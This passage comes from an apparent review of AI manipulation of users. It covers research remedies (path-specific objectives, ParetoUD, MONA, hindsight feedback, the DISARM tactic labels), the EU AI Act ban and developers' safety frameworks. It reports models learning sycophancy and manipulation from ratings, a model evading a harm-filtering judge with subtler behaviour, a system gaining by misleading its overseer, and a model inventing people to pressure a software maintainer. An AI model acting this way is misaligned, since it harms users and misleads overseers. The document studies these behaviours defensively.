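They then applied the method to Krueger and colleagues' news service. They treated users' interests as delicate but not users' loyalty, reasoning that there is nothing wrong with keeping readers by serving them well. They estimated the default in three ways: simulating a random recommender, using a simple rule for how interests usually develop, and assuming that interests stay the same. All three slowed the change in users' interests but did not stop it. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time.

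### No incentive is not the same as no effect

Even random recommendations shift users' interests in this simulation, so a recommender can change those interests without having an incentive to do so. For safety, Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate state to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm.

Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. Political beliefs may be like this, because most people meet influences from many directions and still think for themselves. But this is a hypothesis, and the researchers do not know how to prove that a state is stable.

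They also describe how stability could fail. Suppose the content a reader finds most interesting, given their current views, would also radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to change anyone's views would still show it because it is interesting. The reader could become just as extreme as if the recommender had been trying to radicalise them. Removing the incentive might mean that this no longer counts as manipulation under definitions that require intent, but it would not help the reader.

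Rewarding a system for keeping people as they are would also be a mistake. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having no incentive to change people's preferences and having an incentive to preserve them, and they usually prefer the first. People should be able to change their minds when they meet good arguments. A news app with an incentive to preserve its readers' opinions might bury a well-sourced report because the report would change their minds.

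Path-specific objectives have the clearest guarantee of these methods, but the guarantee applies to a diagram of the world, which someone has to draw correctly. They also have to decide what is delicate and find a way to measure things like beliefs. For effects that unfold over more than one step, even a perfect experiment could not determine the path-specific effect without further assumptions, because nobody can observe what would happen if an action had all its usual effects except those that pass through a person's beliefs. Researchers can calculate the effect in a simulation, but only for simulated people.

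### Which version of the person should count?

Both the preference-shift penalty and the path-specific objective compare the user with another version of that user, such as the person they would have become with a random feed. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues asked more generally whose judgement a system should follow when people change. They modelled people whose ratings of events can change, compared eight objectives in that model, and found a flaw in each.

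| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so influence can pay even in one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock people into old views, or make them miserable in pursuit of old goals |
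| Natural shifts reward | The person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people develop beyond that, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how they develop | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
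| Privileged reward | One version that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push people away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, all of whom must accept the result | May allow only inaction |

The flaw in the initial reward is perhaps the least obvious, which is that a system that follows people's original wishes might still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that follows this ambition encourages him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it. Serving his original preferences has changed them, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to.

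Lock-in is a more ordinary danger. A therapy chatbot might learn what a user called Charlie wants while he still believes his unhealthy habits of thought are sensible. If it keeps trying to satisfy those early preferences, it may go on encouraging the habits after he might otherwise have begun to question them.

The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*. Write EU_θ(π) for the total reward that policy π is expected to earn when a person in cognitive state θ judges every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

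EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ the person could be in.

ParetoUD requires every version of the person to consider the policy at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it picks one that cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another. This allows some influence. For example, a tutor may teach a course that will change a pupil if the pupil would prefer the course to no lessons both before and after taking it.

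The rule is much more restrictive when a person's different selves disagree. By Bob's original ratings, each conspiracy theory the system shows him lowers the total by 110 compared with doing nothing, so any policy that might show him even one fails the test. The only policy left is inaction, which passes automatically because it is the standard of comparison, even though the conspiracy theorist Bob could become would hate it.

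This seems right for Bob. But the numbers are the same for Diana, so the rule also forbids her AI trainer from nudging her to exercise. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system has no unambiguously good action available, developers should ask whether to build it at all. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve.

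### Asking people how they want to be influenced

Diana and Bob may differ in how they feel about the change itself. Diana might be happy to become someone who exercises, while Bob would be appalled at the thought of becoming a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues' model can't express this directly, because it has people rate events, not changes in themselves. They suggest extending the model so that people can also rate moves from one cognitive state to another. A trainer could then nudge Diana because she approves of where the nudging leads.

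People already express such wishes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her original instruction was about how the assistant should treat her future self, so it seems to deserve more weight than an ordinary preference about dinner.

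However, a system can influence these wishes too. An assistant trained to maximise Alice's later satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her to eat vegetables. She would then be sincerely content, and if asked how she wanted the assistant to influence her, she might well describe what it was already doing. Asking her regularly would not solve the problem, just as it would not help with Bob once he had become a conspiracy theorist who wanted to remain one.

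The assistant could instead hold Alice to what she said at the start. That protects her from this kind of influence, but it has the same flaw as the initial reward. Suppose her doctor later tells her that an occasional burger is fine. An assistant that still held her to her original statement would be overriding a reasonable change of mind that it didn't cause.

How people came to want something matters more than what they say they want, and a record of their answers does not show this. Besides relying on wishes stated in advance, developers could give more weight to wishes that people state after some time away from the system. This would reduce the system's opportunities to shape the answers, but time away would not undo lasting changes in what people want.

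### Changing the feedback for language models

More recent work on language models has mostly left these questions about changing selves aside and concentrated on the feedback that models learn from. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to stop a system from learning harmful plans that take many steps. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) Training considers only one step at a time, but an overseer adds a score for how useful each action seems likely to be in the future:

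reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

A sales assistant could spend nine messages making a customer anxious and then offer an expensive product in the tenth. Ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole conversation would give the early messages some credit for the sale. MONA gives the third message credit only if the overseer thinks, at that point, that the message is a good one to send. The overseer must decide without seeing what happened next, because if approval depended on results, a scheme that worked could earn reward again.

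A system trained with a short horizon, one step at a time, may be useless for long tasks. This method addresses that weakness by letting the system pursue long-term plans, but only those that make sense to the overseer. The system may therefore miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for future systems with superhuman abilities and did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

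MONA leaves in place two incentives relevant to manipulation. Flattery can earn reward within a single reply, so the method cannot eliminate sycophancy. The system also still gains by convincing its overseer that an action will turn out well, even if it won't.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) addresses that second problem. When users rate a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation, they are partly predicting how the advice will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced their prediction. *Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* postpones the rating until another model has simulated the outcome of the user's decision and the evaluator has seen it.

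The simulation must not depend on what the chatbot said. A shopping assistant can persuade a customer that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't, but the simulated television still won't have it. The customer discovers the problem and rates the assistant badly. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the assistant can't add to them, so training gives it no incentive to try.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to advise shoppers, using a larger language model to simulate the customers. They then tested the trained models on 200 people. Each person had to shop for an item with a particular feature and could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. Buying an item without the feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying an item with the feature scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable item, so paying $400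 when the cheapest was $300 scored 0.75.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Satisfaction ratings at the end of the conversation were about the same for both chatbots. A company that collected only those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot, even though the other one left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

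This is the most encouraging result so far for a change in training, but it comes from an easy case. The customer can check whether a television has 8K resolution on the day it arrives. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture outcomes that develop through many stages, as the effects of advice about a marriage or a career would.

Feedback given in hindsight also depends on the person still having the preferences they started with. It corrects false expectations, but if the conversation has changed what the person wants, their later rating reflects the new preferences. Bob would look back on his conversion to conspiracy theories with satisfaction. In that case, delayed feedback has the same flaw as the final reward in Carroll and colleagues' comparison.

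Developers can also examine a source of feedback before they train on it. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations, also tested whether a preference model, which stands in for raters in RLHF, would favour potentially harmful conversations as users did. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. Generating more answers per prompt makes the model's preferences show more strongly in the answers that are kept. The researchers found no strong preference for potentially harmful answers.

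The researchers still doubted that ordinary preference models would reliably reduce the problem, because ratings may mostly capture how satisfied people are at that moment. They suggested rewarding *empowerment* explicitly. If a user asks whether to forgive a friend, for example, the model might get a higher reward for asking what matters to the user, or for checking that the user really wants a verdict, than for giving one. This proposal has no results yet. It would also take some care to get right, since many people who ask for an opinion do want one.

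### Showing people the tactics

Another approach is to leave the incentive in place and try to make the manipulation fail. Smith and colleagues tested this with DISARM, the interface that labels manipulative tactics during a conversation. Their 488 participants each asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

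About half the participants saw an ordinary chat window. The others got a warning after the chatbot's third reply and a short tour of the interface. From then on, a small tag under a reply showed whether it used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic and explained the hidden goal it might serve.

People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal in the ordinary window and 3.3 points with DISARM. People who saw the labels also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 compared with 5.0 on a seven-point scale). The labels had a smaller effect on whether people planned to follow its advice.

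Few of them confronted the chatbot. They carried on with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5%. They were about six times as likely to dispute what it said as to challenge its motives. People who pushed back more tended to change their beliefs less, but this may only mean that people who are hard to persuade argue more.

The main obstacle to using such a tool is that DISARM relied on the chatbot's own plans instead of detecting manipulation. Before each reply, the chatbot chose a tactic and a hidden goal, and the interface read them from its plan. A commercial chatbot would not supply such a plan. Smith and colleagues also tried having a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, but its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, little better than chance. The annotators' agreement with each other was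 only moderate, at 0.35 to 0.49. A chatbot that had learned through training to manipulate people might have no plan to read, or its plan might not describe what it is doing.

The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot, so we don't know how much of the effect came from accurate labels and how much from a general warning that would also make people distrust good advice. A tool that often mislabelled honest replies could harm people by leading them to ignore medical or financial help they need. The study covered only one conversation per person, and people may stop noticing labels they see every day.

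If developers kept training a chatbot on ratings from people who used such a tool, the chatbot could learn tactics that the tool misses. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used a judge to filter out harmful conversations, and their model learned subtler harmful behavior. Keeping the tool's labels out of training entirely would reduce this risk, but the ratings would still come from people who had seen the labels.

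## Which manipulation do laws and AI developers forbid?

Developers don't have to adopt any of these remedies, but they do have to follow the law and the rules they have written for themselves. The most direct legal ban is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which forbids anyone to sell or use AI in the EU for any of the practices it lists. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*), and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

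### The EU's ban on manipulation

A guide by Germany's regulator, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, breaks the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
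4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Under the Act's third condition, the system must make people appreciably worse at reaching an informed decision, and they must make a decision they would not otherwise have made. A regulator therefore needs some idea of what a user would have done without the system, which is as hard to establish in law as in research.

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques. This made a large difference because hardly any of the systems that researchers worry about use subliminal messages.

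The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even if nobody intended any manipulation. Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", its third condition refers to an objective *or* an effect. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, support this reading. They mention systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data, or because such techniques get good human feedback, as happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues. In one of the guidelines' examples, a well-being chatbot leads users into dangerous habits, such as exercising hard without rest or water. The ban applies if some users could be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, even though the provider wanted to make people healthier.

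The guidelines are not binding, however, so a court could still give "purposefully" a narrower meaning.

It is also not quite settled whether manipulation has to be hidden to be banned. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the ban as aimed at AI that steers people without their noticing. But one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes that precede its articles) mentions techniques that people are aware of and still cannot control or resist. The ban could therefore cover open manipulation, such as tempting a recovering alcoholic to drink.

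### What counts as significant harm?

The requirement of significant harm probably excludes more manipulation from the ban than the other three conditions combined. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may feel stressed and unwell for a while, but the Commission does not regard this as significant harm, given the benefit to their health.

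Susser and colleagues would object that hidden influence wrongs people even when it helps them. In the terms used by El-Sayed and colleagues, that wrong is a process harm, and the Act bans certain methods only if they also lead to outcome harm.

The same recital mentions harm that builds up over time, so the harm need not come from a single decision. The guidelines discuss companion apps that use humanlike features and emotional cues to make people dependent on them, which could lead to harm as serious as suicidal behaviour. A regulator could therefore look at months of conversations together, but it would still have to show that the app's techniques, and not the loneliness that led someone to download it, were likely to cause the harm.

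### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities. According to EPR, a European network of disability service providers, this ban covers people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a hidden or deceptive technique. An app that openly pressed people in severe debt to take out ruinous loans could fall under it.

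Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act does not list gullibility or loneliness as a vulnerability. It would protect users like the gullible minority in Williams and colleagues' experiment only if they were, for example, children or very poor. To protect the others, a regulator would have to rely on the general ban on manipulation.

### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left its existing bans on manipulation unchanged. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS, the amendment took effect on 27 July and added two prohibited practices to Article 5. Both concern AI-generated sexual images.

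The new rules are still somewhat relevant here because of how they assign responsibility. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that under the amendment, it matters whether a provider has put "reasonable and adequate safety measures" in place. A regulator can examine those measures without working out what the provider or the model intended.

The note also lists formal investigations by the Commission and by British and Irish regulators, all about sexualised images. No fine or judgment under the manipulation ban seems to have been published by early December 2026, so lawyers still have to guess how much harm counts as significant.

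### The code of practice and American state laws

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must consider, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code covers manipulation that strategically distorts what large populations or important decision-makers believe and do.

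The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in 2026 partly to meet the code, shows how little this may require in practice. It sets three tiers of increasing danger, with examples, for each of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but it sets no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

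That is reasonable for influence operations, where investigators can look for networks of accounts that post the same propaganda. It is less suited to manipulation that a model has learned by itself, since there may be no suspicious customer to find. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update only after the public had used it for several days.

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companion services to tell users they are not talking to a human, and to repeat this at least every three hours in a long conversation. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires a similar notice whenever a reasonable person might be misled into thinking the bot is human. If the operator knows a user is a child, the bot must also suggest a break every three hours. Both laws require operators to have a procedure for responding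 to users who express suicidal thoughts.

Neither law forbids a bot from making someone feel guilty for leaving. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines use to keep people playing, but legislators removed that restriction. Washington State's HB 2225, from 2026, more directly targets manipulative ways of keeping children engaged.

### Developers' thresholds

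Several AI companies have also published frameworks that commit them to extra precautions once a model becomes dangerous enough. Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale.

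Google could still release a model that reached the threshold, but it would have to add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It could consider whether rival models with weaker safeguards were already available.

The threshold is very high. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it. Akbulut and colleagues had found that this model could sway how people divided imaginary money between invented funds, but that is evidently far from severe harm. Google has introduced a lower level of concern, covering significant but not severe harm, for some risks but not for manipulation.

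Google classifies manipulation as *misuse*, which it defines as a threat actor using a model to cause harm. That definition would not cover a model that learned to manipulate its users because they rewarded it for doing so. Another part of Google's framework deals with misaligned models and tracks whether they could get around basic oversight. That part might cover a model that manipulated its own supervisors, but probably not one that manipulated a customer.

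OpenAI once had a threshold of this kind and dropped it. Persuasion was one of four risks tracked in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, its first framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released on 15 April 2025, removed it. The new version tracks a capability only if the risk is

- plausible;
- measurable;
- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
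- net new, meaning impossible with the tools of 2021; and
- instantaneous or irremediable.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and said it would handle them through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

Propaganda is older than 2021, and its effects are rarely instantaneous. But the criteria also leave out gradual harm on a very large scale. If bad but flattering advice cost each of a billion users $200 over a year, the harm would total $200 billion without being instantaneous. It might not be irremediable either, because people could stop taking the advice.

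In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe interpreted the change to mean that OpenAI no longer treated persuasion as a core risk, but as a matter for society and regulators, or for its other policies. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that OpenAI saw persuasion as a mundane and reversible problem, and that it would not stay mundane or reversible as models improved.

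Ten days after OpenAI dropped the category, it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The old framework would probably not have prevented this, because a model can flatter people without being unusually persuasive. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework again in August 2026, after a new model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the April 2025 framework on 1 September.

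### Developers' rules for how models behave

Companies also write rules for what a model should say and do, and these come closer to addressing learned manipulation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, which again mainly concerns misuse. But in October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) explain that this section discourages language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. It is a "root" rule, so a company that builds a companion app on OpenAI's models cannot switch it off.

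OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also commits the company to optimising for benefit to the user, not for revenue or time online that does the user no good. This commitment addresses the incentive to manipulate as well as the behaviour. Outsiders can't easily check it, though, because they don't see the rewards used in training.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has the broadest rule. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass someone's rational agency. As a rough test, the constitution says something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling people how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset when they find out. It tells Claude not to flatter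 people or try to increase their engagement or reliance for its own sake.

This rule is close to the philosophical definitions, and a guilt trip can break it even if nobody suffers significant harm. But these documents only describe how companies want models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in an earlier version that the assistant should not agree with everything like a sycophant, but two months later ChatGPT did roughly that. Six months after Anthropic published the constitution, Claude Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer.

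The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Needs intent? | Must be hidden? | Needs harm? | Which methods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, significant | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive |
| EU ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | No | No | Yes, significant | Exploiting age, disability, or social or economic situation |
| New York and California companion laws | No | They require notice that the bot is not human | No | No general ban on manipulation |
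| Google's threshold | Yes, someone must misuse the model | No | Yes, severe | Any that change beliefs and behaviour enough |
| OpenAI's behavioural rules | No | No | No | Includes fostering isolation or reliance, and sycophancy |
| Anthropic's constitution | No | No, but secrecy is a warning sign | No | Exploiting weaknesses or bypassing reason |

### A bot that pleads and an assistant that flatters

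Suppose a companion bot answers "goodnight" with "Please don't leave me alone again", and the user feels guilty and stays for ten more minutes. The plea is arguably deceptive, and it changed what the user did. But ten minutes is not significant harm, so the EU's ban would not apply. If the same bot made a user so dependent that he stopped sleeping or seeing his friends, a regulator would have a much stronger case. The New York and California laws would require notices but would not forbid the plea. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules both count against it, but they cover only apps that run on their models, and an app's maker can choose a model with no such rules.

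Suppose an assistant has learned from user ratings to praise every business plan, and a user puts her savings into a bad one. The loss could well be significant harm, since the Act covers financial interests as well as health. The other conditions are harder to meet. The company could say that its assistant was mistaken about the plan and that nobody purposefully deployed any technique. To answer this, a regulator could test the assistant on good and bad plans and ask for the company's records of what its training had rewarded.

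Google's threshold would not cover the assistant, because nobody misused it and one lost investment is not harm on a severe scale. The assistant would clearly break OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. But the user could not rely on those rules as she could on a law, and she might never learn that they existed.

### Should the law forbid more?

Critics of harm thresholds can point out that learned manipulation may harm each person only slightly but affect a great many people. If pleading bots kept ten million users online for five extra minutes a day, they would use up more than 800,000 hours of people's time daily, yet perhaps no single user could show significant harm. Tests of intent can also miss learned manipulation, because they work best when someone planned the manipulation.

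A much wider ban would also catch ordinary persuasion. Without the harm requirement, regulators would have to decide whether each charity appeal, health campaign or maths tutor used a manipulative technique. To avoid this, the AI Act's recitals state that common, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* describes work by the legal researcher Théo Antunes, who distinguishes five kinds of influence by AI and regards only persuasion through logical reasoning as positive. That would be too strict as a legal test, because a chatbot that reminded a smoker how much his daughter worried about him would be appealing to emotion but might also be giving him an excellent reason to stop.

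Another argument for requiring harm is practical. People cannot yet agree consistently on which methods are manipulative, as the raters' disagreements in Akbulut and colleagues' study showed, so a law that banned manipulative methods regardless of harm would base very large fines on inconsistent judgments. Kenton and colleagues could use a broad definition because a false alarm does far less damage in research than in court.

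A duty of care seems more promising than widening the present ban or relying on it alone. The EU's new rules on sexual images already take a provider's safety measures into account. A similar rule for manipulation could require developers to check what their users' ratings reward before training on them, and to test whether a model treats credulous users differently from others. It would cover unintended manipulation without requiring regulators to judge every emotional sentence. But it would be hard to decide which precautions are reasonable. Standard tests missed the targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues produced, so a developer could pass all of them and still release a model that manipulates a small minority of its users.
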